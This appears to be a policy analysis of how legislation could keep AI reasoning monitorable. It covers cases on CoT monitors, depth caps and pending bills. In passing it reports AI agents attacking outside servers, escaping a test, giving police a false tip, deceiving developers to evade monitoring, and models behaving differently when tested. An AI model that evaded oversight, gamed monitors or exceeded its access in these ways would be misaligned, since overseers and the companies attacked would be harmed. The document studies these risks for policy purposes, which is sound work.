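The tested system may also differ from the one in use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The same could happen with a monitor. Davies and Bearman ask developers to disclose important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use. Even accurate results may not apply in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

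All three companies report uplift in full, and it is the only indicator for which they do, but their results are still hard to compare because they use different tasks, conditions and metrics. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies', it could include only those whose full CoT it could read, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. A regulator with access to every company's CoTs could run the same tests on all their models, which would give each company better evidence of whether its rivals were holding back.

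The hardest failure to fix is an honest report that changes nothing, as happened with Astra. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that a developer could keep reporting worse scores without acting on them. A law could attach a modest consequence by building on the policies that Redwood wants companies to publish. A developer would set its own limit on how far monitorability could fall, and would have to give the regulator a written justification before releasing a model that crossed it. The developer could still set a limit too loose to have any effect, and under a pure disclosure law nobody could make it choose a stricter one.

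## Restricting opaque architectures

A developer could meet every disclosure duty and still build a model whose reasoning nobody can read. To prevent that, a law has to limit what developers may build, use or sell. The options range from a condition in government contracts to an outright ban. The sample clauses below all apply to near-frontier models, as Redwood Research defines them, and the figures in the clauses are illustrative.

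### A condition of government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy opaque models without telling anyone else what to build.

> An agency may buy access to a near-frontier model only if the supplier certifies that the model does its long reasoning in readable text. The supplier must also keep that text for one year so that the agency's inspectors can examine it.

This covers companies that sell models to agencies, including cloud companies that resell them. It could be added to rules that some American states already have. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks for public-sector AI that consist of inventories, impact assessments and human review.

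A single purchasing condition for the whole government would work better than separate ones for each agency, because agencies can disagree about the same supplier. Anthropic expanded an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, despite a Pentagon blacklist, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If every agency wrote its own condition, suppliers would look for the most lenient one.

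The most likely failure is that a company sells agencies a readable model and uses an opaque one everywhere else, including in its own research. A government could instead demand that all of a supplier's near-frontier models be readable. That requirement would apply much more widely, but a company might give up its government contracts if it earned little from them.

### Liability for harm

Liability law makes developers pay after their models have done damage, and the prospect of paying should make them more careful beforehand. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

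For monitorability, ordinary liability has an awkward side effect. Readable reasoning is evidence, and the victims' lawyers can demand to see it. A developer whose agent wrote "this is outside my task" before breaking into a server has a much worse day in court than one whose agent wrote nothing. A law that favoured monitorable systems would have to make the missing record count against the developer:

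> If a near-frontier model causes serious harm and its developer cannot produce a readable record of the reasoning behind the model's actions, the court shall presume that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that it used another method at least as likely to reveal the danger.

Courts can already let jurors assume that evidence was unfavorable to a party that destroyed it despite a duty to keep it. The clause extends that idea to evidence a developer chose never to create. It would need an accompanying duty to keep records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't say what evidence they must keep.

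There is some support for holding developers responsible for their choice of architecture. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, to trace responsibility through five layers of human decisions: the system's objective, its training and architecture, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release. Hilbert holds developers responsible for known kinds of failure even if they can't predict every output. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

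In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue more broadly that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, so advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, which include several besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and gave the police a false tip. Google's Gemini escaped from a test that an outside organisation was running and broke into several companies' systems.

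O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy" and write that AI turned "guilty" that summer. In criminal law, those words usually depend on what someone knew and intended. A model can't be put on trial, but what it was trying to do still matters for deciding what its developer should have done. An agent that enters the wrong server through a typo needs a different remedy from one that recognises a server as off limits and attacks it anyway. METR could tell which of these happened at Hugging Face because it had the agents' reasoning.

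The same record would help with an earlier proposal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which Winter co-wrote, argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws, since agents as competent as human experts will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Anyone checking whether an agent had tried to obey the law would want to know why it acted as it did.

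A legal presumption in victims' favor could make an opaque design unprofitable. Suppose the design saves a developer $500 million a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If victims would win 20% of cases under ordinary rules, the developer's expected liability is $200 million a year, and the design is still profitable. If the presumption raises their chance of winning to 70%, the expected liability rises to $700 million a year, which exceeds the savings.

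But a developer that could pay at most $30 billion before going bankrupt would face an expected bill of only $210 million, even with the presumption. Liability is therefore likely to fail for the disasters that worry people most. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though insurers would also struggle to cover such large losses.

### A safety case before training or use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument and supply the evidence, rather than wait for a regulator to find a problem.

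> A developer must give the regulator a safety case before starting a large training run for a near-frontier model that loops its internal states, or that is more than 1.5 times as deep as the developer's previous such model. The safety case must show that the developer will be able to detect planned sabotage, deception and attempts to escape control. The developer must update the case before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model.

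"Deep" here refers to opaque serial depth. The clause covers only developers that change their architecture. Its weakest form would let a developer go ahead as soon as it had filed the document. A stronger form would require the regulator's approval, or let the regulator order changes, as some pending bills would allow.

For an ordinary model, the argument might rest on tests showing two things: that the model can't plan serious sabotage without writing its reasoning down, and that a monitor catches the plan when it does. A developer that added looping would have to repeat both sets of tests. If the model reasoned wholly in internal states, the first part of the argument would fail, and the developer would need another way to detect the plan. One candidate is "activation probes", which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. According to Business Today, OpenAI already uses them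 as an early layer of its monitoring, before other models review the model's reasoning and use of tools. Showing that probes alone work as well would be much harder.

OpenAI has endorsed the general idea. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

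According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under OpenAI's guidelines automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought (CoT), and developers should set blocking thresholds for how often models recognise tests. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run and alert a person on call.

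The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which comes after a developer has chosen its architecture. By that stage, the developer has paid for the first part of training, which is often very expensive, and would be reluctant to start again. A statute should require the developer to make the case for its architecture earlier, as the sample clause does.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. Its own advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee. This is an improvement, but the company still judges its own safety cases. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). A statutory duty would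 bind the competitor too.

A regulator might also receive a long and plausible document that its staff can't challenge. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and expects a full one to easily run to hundreds of pages. The developer knows the model far better than the regulator does, and it wants the regulator to accept its case. The law could partly correct for this by charging developers a fee that pays independent experts to write the opposing case.

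### A minimum monitorability score

A minimum score would leave the architecture alone and test the finished model. Existing tests aren't reliable enough for this, so the clause should wait for better ones:

> A developer may not release a near-frontier model unless a monitor chosen by the regulator catches at least 75% of the harmful behaviour in the regulator's test and wrongly flags no more than 1% of the harmless behaviour. This section takes effect once two independent laboratories, testing the same models, get results within five percentage points of each other.

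This option would cover every developer of a near-frontier model, whatever the model's design, so it is the only one that directly addresses training that makes the chain of thought look cleaner. The clause as drafted doesn't cover models used only inside the company. Legislators could extend it to internal use, but that would require many more tests.

The regulator would have to build much of the test itself. OpenAI has released most of its evaluations, but some rely on private or restricted data, and developers could train on any test that was fully public. A model could also pass by luck. If the test contains 200 harmful cases and the monitor's true success rate with a model is 72%, the model would still pass about one time in five. A developer that took five fresh versions of the test and submitted the best result would pass about two times in three. The regulator should therefore run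 the test and decide beforehand how many attempts count.

The most likely failure is that a developer trains its model until its chain of thought passes the monitor, which is more serious than a model passing by luck. A developer that needs three more percentage points to release a product worth billions has a strong reason to do this, and the score would rise while the chain of thought became less informative. A pass mark would therefore need a companion rule against training on the monitor's verdicts, and inspectors with access to training records to enforce it.

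### A cap on depth

A cap would set a limit that developers could check before training:

> No developer may train, use or supply a near-frontier model whose opaque serial depth, calculated by the regulator's published method, is more than twice that of the deepest open model that reasoned in text when this Act took effect. The calculation must include internal states that one model passes to another.

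The limit would not apply to small research models. The clause would also need a threshold based on training compute, which a developer can check in advance.

The open models that Sheffield and colleagues found reasoning in text had depths of at most 17,000, so the cap would be at most about 34,000. At the growth they expect from ordinary scaling, the deepest such models would reach the cap in about three and a half years. The cap treats looped and ordinary models of the same depth alike, which is sensible because both can do the same amount of sequential reasoning before they have to write anything.

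The limit will probably be too loose to prevent moderate losses of monitorability. A 60-layer model that ran a third of its layers eight times would pass easily, and Astra very probably would too. A much tighter cap would catch more looped models but would also outlaw ordinary models that nobody has trouble reading. The reason for a cap is to prevent a jump to designs hundreds of times deeper, and the exact number hardly matters for that purpose.

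### A ban

A ban would forbid a type of architecture however well a developer could justify it. The wording needs care, because a ban on "reasoning in internal states" would outlaw every transformer. A more exact clause would be:

> No person may train, use or supply a near-frontier model that returns its internal states to an earlier layer, or passes them to another model, without first converting them into readable text.

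This ban covers anyone who builds, runs or sells a model with an opaque architecture, including companies that import one. It forbids any number of extra loops, even one.

A clever engineer could quickly get around a ban on looping layers. If running a block of layers eight times in a loop is illegal, the developer can describe it as eight consecutive blocks with identical weights. The computation is the same and the software still needs to store the block only once, but under this description no state returns to an earlier layer. A court might reject that argument, but a depth cap would cover the extra computation without any dispute about what counts as a loop.

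A ban could also forbid useful designs that do little harm, since Wang and colleagues did not find that looped models as a class are less monitorable.

### Three models under the six rules

Suppose a developer's existing model is a standard 60-layer transformer with a depth of 5,160. The developer is considering a lightly looped version that runs 20 of the layers three times, for a depth of 8,600, and another version that reasons wholly in internal states for 1,000 steps before answering, for a depth of 5,160,000. All three models are near-frontier.

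Suppose also that the regulator's monitor catches 70% of harmful behaviour in the standard model, 80% in the looped one and 30% in the latent one, with few false alarms. It catches less in the standard model than in the looped one because the standard model's training rewarded brevity, so that model often writes very little.

| Rule | Standard | Lightly looped | Wholly latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | Eligible | Eligible if its long reasoning is still in text | Ineligible |
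| Liability presumption | Applies if the reasoning behind the harm is missing | Same, with more risk of gaps | Applies unless another method was as good |
| Safety case | Unnecessary | Necessary, since it loops | Necessary, and very hard to make |
| Minimum score of 75% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Depth cap of 34,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails, at about 150 times the cap |
| Ban | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |

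A law would not need careful drafting to deal with the latent model. Choosing between the other two models is harder because the minimum score and the ban give opposite answers. The ban would require the developer to keep selling the model that is harder to monitor. The minimum score would require it to switch to the looped model, which might encourage it to use a little more looping next time.

### The precedent of the 1994 wiretap law

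The cap and the ban are design standards, which dictate how a developer must build a product. The minimum score is a performance standard, which sets the result the product must achieve. The safety case requirement combines the two, because a design change triggers it but the developer meets it with evidence about results.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is an American example of a performance standard for keeping a technology open to inspection. Congress passed it in 1994 so that police could keep tapping telephone networks as the networks changed. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a telephone carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authorisation, while protecting the privacy of everyone else's. Carriers had four years to prepare.

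CALEA gives law enforcement no power to require a specific design or to prohibit a carrier from adopting any equipment, service or feature. A monitorability law with the same restriction could set a minimum score but could not cap depth or ban an architecture, so CALEA is a precedent against such a ban.

The Act also has a safe harbour. According to the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* and the provisions that follow it, a carrier complies if it meets a published standard from an industry association or standards body. If no standard exists, the carrier may still introduce a new technology but must meet the underlying duty. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to write a better one.

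Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form the tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This body could write such standards for AI. A monitorability law could accept them as a safe harbour, but it should also copy the right to challenge them. Otherwise three developers would write the standards that they and their smaller competitors had to meet.

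Several of CALEA's less famous provisions would also be useful:

- A court can enforce the duty if compliance is reasonably achievable, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. An AI developer that knowingly built its products on an opaque design couldn't then escape by pleading that retraining was too expensive.
- Carriers didn't have to modify equipment already in use on 1 January 1995 unless the government paid or they replaced or significantly upgraded it. AI companies replace their models so often that a similar exemption would expire quickly without costing the public anything.
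- A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key. Likewise, a developer of an open model shouldn't be responsible if a customer later retrains it to reason in code.

The comparison with wiretaps has limits. A wiretap is easy to test because the officer either receives the call or doesn't. Monitorability comes in degrees, and a model, unlike a telephone exchange, may behave differently when it recognises a test. This is the main reason to consider design standards for AI. They are crude, but a developer can apply them before training, and a model can't get around them by changing its behaviour when tested.

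Security researchers have long criticised CALEA, arguing that equipment built for police wiretaps can also let intruders listen. Congress anticipated some of this risk and required carriers to ensure that interceptions within their premises begin only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of an employee. But that rule doesn't stop someone who has already broken in. In 2024, hackers whom US officials linked to China got into several American telephone companies and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

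A monitorability law needn't create the same weakness, because the developer can read its own model's reasoning without giving anyone else a live connection. The stored text is the greater worry, because raw CoTs can contain customers' secrets and dangerous technical information. A law that made companies keep years of them would create an attractive target for hackers. The retention periods in the purchasing and liability rules should be short, with strict limits on access and a duty to delete the text when the period ends.

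### Avoiding lock-in and false assurance

One objection to all of these rules is that they could freeze AI design around the transformers of 2026. A later architecture might reason in internal states and yet be safer, if researchers learned to read those states better than they can now read text. A depth cap would block it, and companies would have less reason to invest in the research that might make it possible. The remedy is an exemption based on results:

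> The regulator must exempt a design from the depth limit if independent tests show that overseers can detect dangerous behaviour in it at least as reliably as in the reference models named when this Act took effect.

The fixed date matters because, if the law instead compared each new design with the best model on sale at the time, any gradual decline in how easily models can be monitored would lower the standard.

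The exemption would be useless if nobody could build an opaque model to study. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers develop ways to monitor and control next-generation architectures, in case efforts to preserve the existing ones fail. Models well below the frontier should need no permission. For larger experiments, the regulator could license a limited number of isolated prototypes, on condition that the developer shares what it learns about monitoring them.

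Fixed numbers also go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold falls by a factor of 16 relative to the frontier in two years. The Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them. A monitorability law should require the regulator to review its depth limit, reference models and tests every year, and to publish its reasons even when it changes nothing.

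An expiry clause goes further by requiring the legislature to vote to keep the rule. Four years would be reasonable for a cap or a ban, given how quickly ordinary scaling would reach the cap. However, developers could prepare an opaque model and wait for the rule to expire. To make waiting less attractive, the duty to file a safety case should continue after the cap or ban expires, so that developers would still have to justify the model.

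The objection that an architecture rule could give false assurance is harder to answer. A model can comply with the rule and still leave out of its chain of thought what an overseer most needs to know. If the government certifies that model as monitorable, the public might reasonably assume that someone has it under control.

The people using the monitors could make the same mistake. Spatola argues that policymakers who require a human in the loop may confuse human presence with human judgement. In his research, systems that only gave people answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and this reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. The experiments studied decisions made with AI advice, not CoT monitoring, but staff who see a monitor report "nothing suspicious" ten thousand times could easily come to rely on it too much and miss errors as well.

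The law can at least avoid encouraging this. It should state that compliance is neither evidence that a model is safe nor a defence against a claim for harm. Korbak and colleagues recommended CoT monitoring alongside existing safety methods, so a developer shouldn't be able to drop another safeguard because its model has passed. Any certificate should cover one version of a model and expire after six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or a monitor misses a serious incident.

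## Existing laws and pending bills that could carry a requirement

Legislators may be able to impose one of these duties without a new statute. Several laws already make frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and bills in Congress would add outside inspection. The EU's code of practice mentions chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning by name, but the main American texts use broader words, such as "monitoring" and "oversight", so drafters would have to build on that wording or amend it.

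### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a company-wide plan, called a frontier AI framework, for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defines these as risks that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must also cover independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident response. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CNA.

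SB 53 doesn't mention models' chain of thought, but two of its provisions come close to covering it. The framework the law requires from developers must address the risk that a model used inside the company evades the company's oversight. A developer would struggle to explain how it would notice this without discussing whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. Developers must also tell the state if a model deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring. This reporting duty applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

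The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a pledge written into a framework becomes a legal duty. If OpenAI moved its April promises about training and reporting into its framework, California's attorney general could seek a fine if the company broke them. OpenAI could still drop a promise by changing the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

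State officials can't add monitorability to the list of required topics themselves. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to some of the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. The amendment could be short:

> A large frontier developer's framework shall describe how the developer measures whether overseers can detect dangerous behaviour from its models' reasoning, and what it will do if that ability declines. The developer shall publish the results for each new frontier model it releases.

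Officials have more freedom in how they apply the existing text. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. The state could announce that it expects a framework to explain how the company would notice if its models became harder to monitor. Companies could legally ignore the announcement, but it would make a vague framework look worse.

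New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. If the office's power to make rules extends to the content of developers' reports, New York could require monitorability results without passing a new law.

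Illinois has enacted SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The amendment above would therefore need little rewriting for New York or Illinois.

Utah might become the fourth. Its HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed in 2026, but its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Adding a sentence on monitorability to a bill that he is still redrafting would be easier than reopening a law that companies have already prepared for.

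Two other California bills are useful mainly as models for verification. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. California's two-year session ended on 30 November 2026, so any bill that had not become law by then has to be reintroduced.

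A legislator drafting a monitorability requirement should prefer AB 1405's register of auditors to SB 813's certificates. Because those certificates would protect developers in court, companies would have a strong reason to seek out a lenient certifier.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill that could include a monitorability requirement is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four colleagues. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would administer it. The bill would create three tiers of duties, with each tier including the duties of the tiers below it.

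| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to | A public report on each new model released, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published framework, a yearly audit of compliance with it, registration, and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
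| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It also welcomes the July bill's closing of a loophole in the June draft. That draft applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have been exempt from them. The July bill sets no minimum revenue for the lowest tier and counts spending in the others.

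The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A developer that trained a latent-reasoning model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations would therefore have no obligations for that model, even if it matched the best models on the market, unless Congress let the under secretary add models based on their capability.

The bill doesn't mention the CoT, opaque architectures or monitorability. It requires the under secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days. Those rules must cover each item on the bill's list "at a minimum", so the under secretary could probably add monitorability. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rule-making power as narrow, and a developer could quote that word in court. Adding monitorability to the bill's list would be safer.

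The public report on each model is a weaker place for a monitorability requirement, because developers may redact trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a company could argue that a CoT monitor's test results are both. The company would have to justify the redaction publicly and send the full version to the under secretary, so the government would still see the results. If the public is meant to see them too, the amendment has to bar developers from redacting headline monitorability scores.

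### Reporting models that deceive their developers

The federal FRONTIER Act copies much of California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the clause about a model that deceives its developer. But California requires a report of loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the federal bill has no such condition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count under the bill but not under that part of California's law.

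Neither definition would have covered the drop in monitorability that OpenAI found in Astra, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning hasn't deceived anybody. The clause covers deception but does not cover whether the developer can still notice it.

This gives developers an incentive to make their models harder to monitor. Suppose two developers have models that try to evade monitoring equally often. The first can read its model's reasoning, so it catches ten attempts and has to report the serious ones. The second has moved to latent reasoning, which it can't read, so it catches one attempt and reports at most that one. The second developer looks safer in the government's records and has complied fully, because the 72-hour deadline begins only when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred.

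A legislature could correct this by requiring developers to report a large loss of monitorability. The requirement might apply when a monitor misses twice as much harmful behaviour as it did with the developer's previous model on the same tests. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 20%, the developer would have to report the change whether or not it had caught the new model doing anything wrong. The under secretary could also compare companies' incident numbers more fairly, knowing how much harmful behaviour each company was likely to miss.

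### What the federal verifiers could do

The bill is stronger on verification. A very large developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. That should include raw CoTs and, where they matter, architecture specifications, which Anthropic does not share with evaluators under its current arrangement with METR. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. The assessment would cover internal models as well as released ones.

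The verifier would judge the company's "risk-monitoring", among other things, and CoT monitoring seems to fit that term. But the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could concede that a looped model was harder to monitor and still pass by arguing that it would be enormously useful. An amendment could require the verifier to report on monitorability separately, so that promised benefits can't offset a decline in it.

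The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was addressing the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether this was enough. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government. It doesn't clearly allow a fine for a developer that responds honestly but leaves the problem unfixed. Trahan's revisions of 19 November include corrective orders, which would address this if they let the government compel a repair.

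Verification would also start slowly. The licensing rules may take 180 days, and a developer's duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the under secretary licenses the first one that can take clients. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the government took all the time allowed, the first assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028. Any monitorability duty that needs to take effect sooner should go into the framework or the incident reports.

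### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison.

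The secretary could make an order conditional on a specified safeguard, such as by allowing a company to use a model internally only while a CoT monitor is running. But losing the ability to read a model's reasoning wouldn't normally justify an order. The secretary would need evidence of a present or impending catastrophe, and opaque models are worrying partly because they may not provide that evidence.

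The bill's exclusivity clause could also affect a separate architecture law. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause probably wouldn't block a depth cap that applied to every developer in advance, because the cap would rest on other grounds. It might block a later law that let an agency stop a particular opaque model as an emergency, unless that law expressly referred to this section.

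Events in June 2026 help explain the clause. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and removed the controls by the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The government evidently already has some power to take a model off the market, but nobody has written down when it may use that power, so developers can't plan for it when choosing an architecture.

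### Other proposals in Congress

Senators have been discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers. Reuters reported in September that the bill would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a company's products and ask the company for evidence that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could stop the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court.

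The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The bill's effect on monitorability depends almost entirely on how it defines that word. It could define reasonable steps to include showing that overseers can detect planned sabotage, which would amount to the safety case described earlier. Without a definition, a company could argue that looping was reasonable because its competitors were doing it.

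A narrower bill would be easier to adapt. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that two Democrats and two Republicans, led by Chris Coons and Katie Britt, wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Monitorability results would be a natural addition to those disclosures. A House bill introduced on 25 June would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Those reports could also cover what a model can do without a written CoT, since this ability makes the other capabilities harder to notice.

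The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require a government review before release. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that the developer would generally have to adopt its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

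The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model's ability to escape oversight isn't on the list, so Congress would have to add it. The review would also come at a poor time for enforcing rules on architecture, because the developer would already have trained the model. It would be better suited to enforcing a minimum monitorability score, if a reliable one existed.

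The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, comes closer to a monitorability requirement. Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe it as requiring certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. Congress could add a duty to keep the ability to monitor those systems, since the ability to shut them down is of little use to someone who can't tell when to do it.

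None of these bills had become law by December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors will then have to introduce new versions, which could include a monitorability requirement.

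### What the FTC can do about a broken pledge

The FTC can already act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. CNA notes that these could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. For a first offence, it usually obtains an order forbidding the practice, and the company risks fines if it breaks the order.

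The FTC would have its strongest case against a company that made a false statement of fact, such as telling business customers that it never trained its models on a monitor's verdicts when its records showed that it did. OpenAI's promise to "aim to avoid" strong pressure on the chain of thought is much harder to enforce, because the company could apply such pressure without having lied about its aim. A company that withdraws a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, has probably deceived nobody.

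The FTC can punish some dishonest pledges, but it can't make a company promise anything. If it enforced pledges aggressively, lawyers would advise their clients to make vaguer ones. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing guidance that treats specific monitorability claims as important to customers, and by focusing on companies that misreport test results. The guidance would help most alongside a law that required companies to report those results.

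### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already covers the leading developers, including American ones that sell in Europe. It presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. The same monitorability clause could therefore apply to different models under each law.

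Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An official could therefore already ask whether a model loops. The European Commission can run its own evaluations and demand access to a model. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model from the market.

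The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, much more than most fines in the American texts. Breaking a single reporting or verification duty under the FRONTIER Act for a whole year could cost at most $365 million, and a single violation of SB 53 at most $1 million. Breaking one of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders for more than 120 days, however, could cost over $1.2 billion.

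The code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories must assess the risk of loss of control and describe each model's architecture in broad terms in a report to the AI Office.

The chapter mentions chain-of-thought reasoning in two places. It lists transparency into that reasoning as a possible safety measure, under emerging techniques. Signatories must choose appropriate measures, but they don't have to choose that one. The chapter also requires signatories to give independent outside evaluators access to a model's chains of thought after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

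The duty on access has a serious gap, because it applies only if chains of thought are available. A developer that moved all of a model's reasoning into latent states could comply without handing anything over. A revised code could close the gap by requiring developers that can't provide a readable chain of thought to explain why, and to show evaluators another way of detecting the same behaviour. It could also make chain-of-thought transparency, now an option, a default that developers need a reason to depart from.

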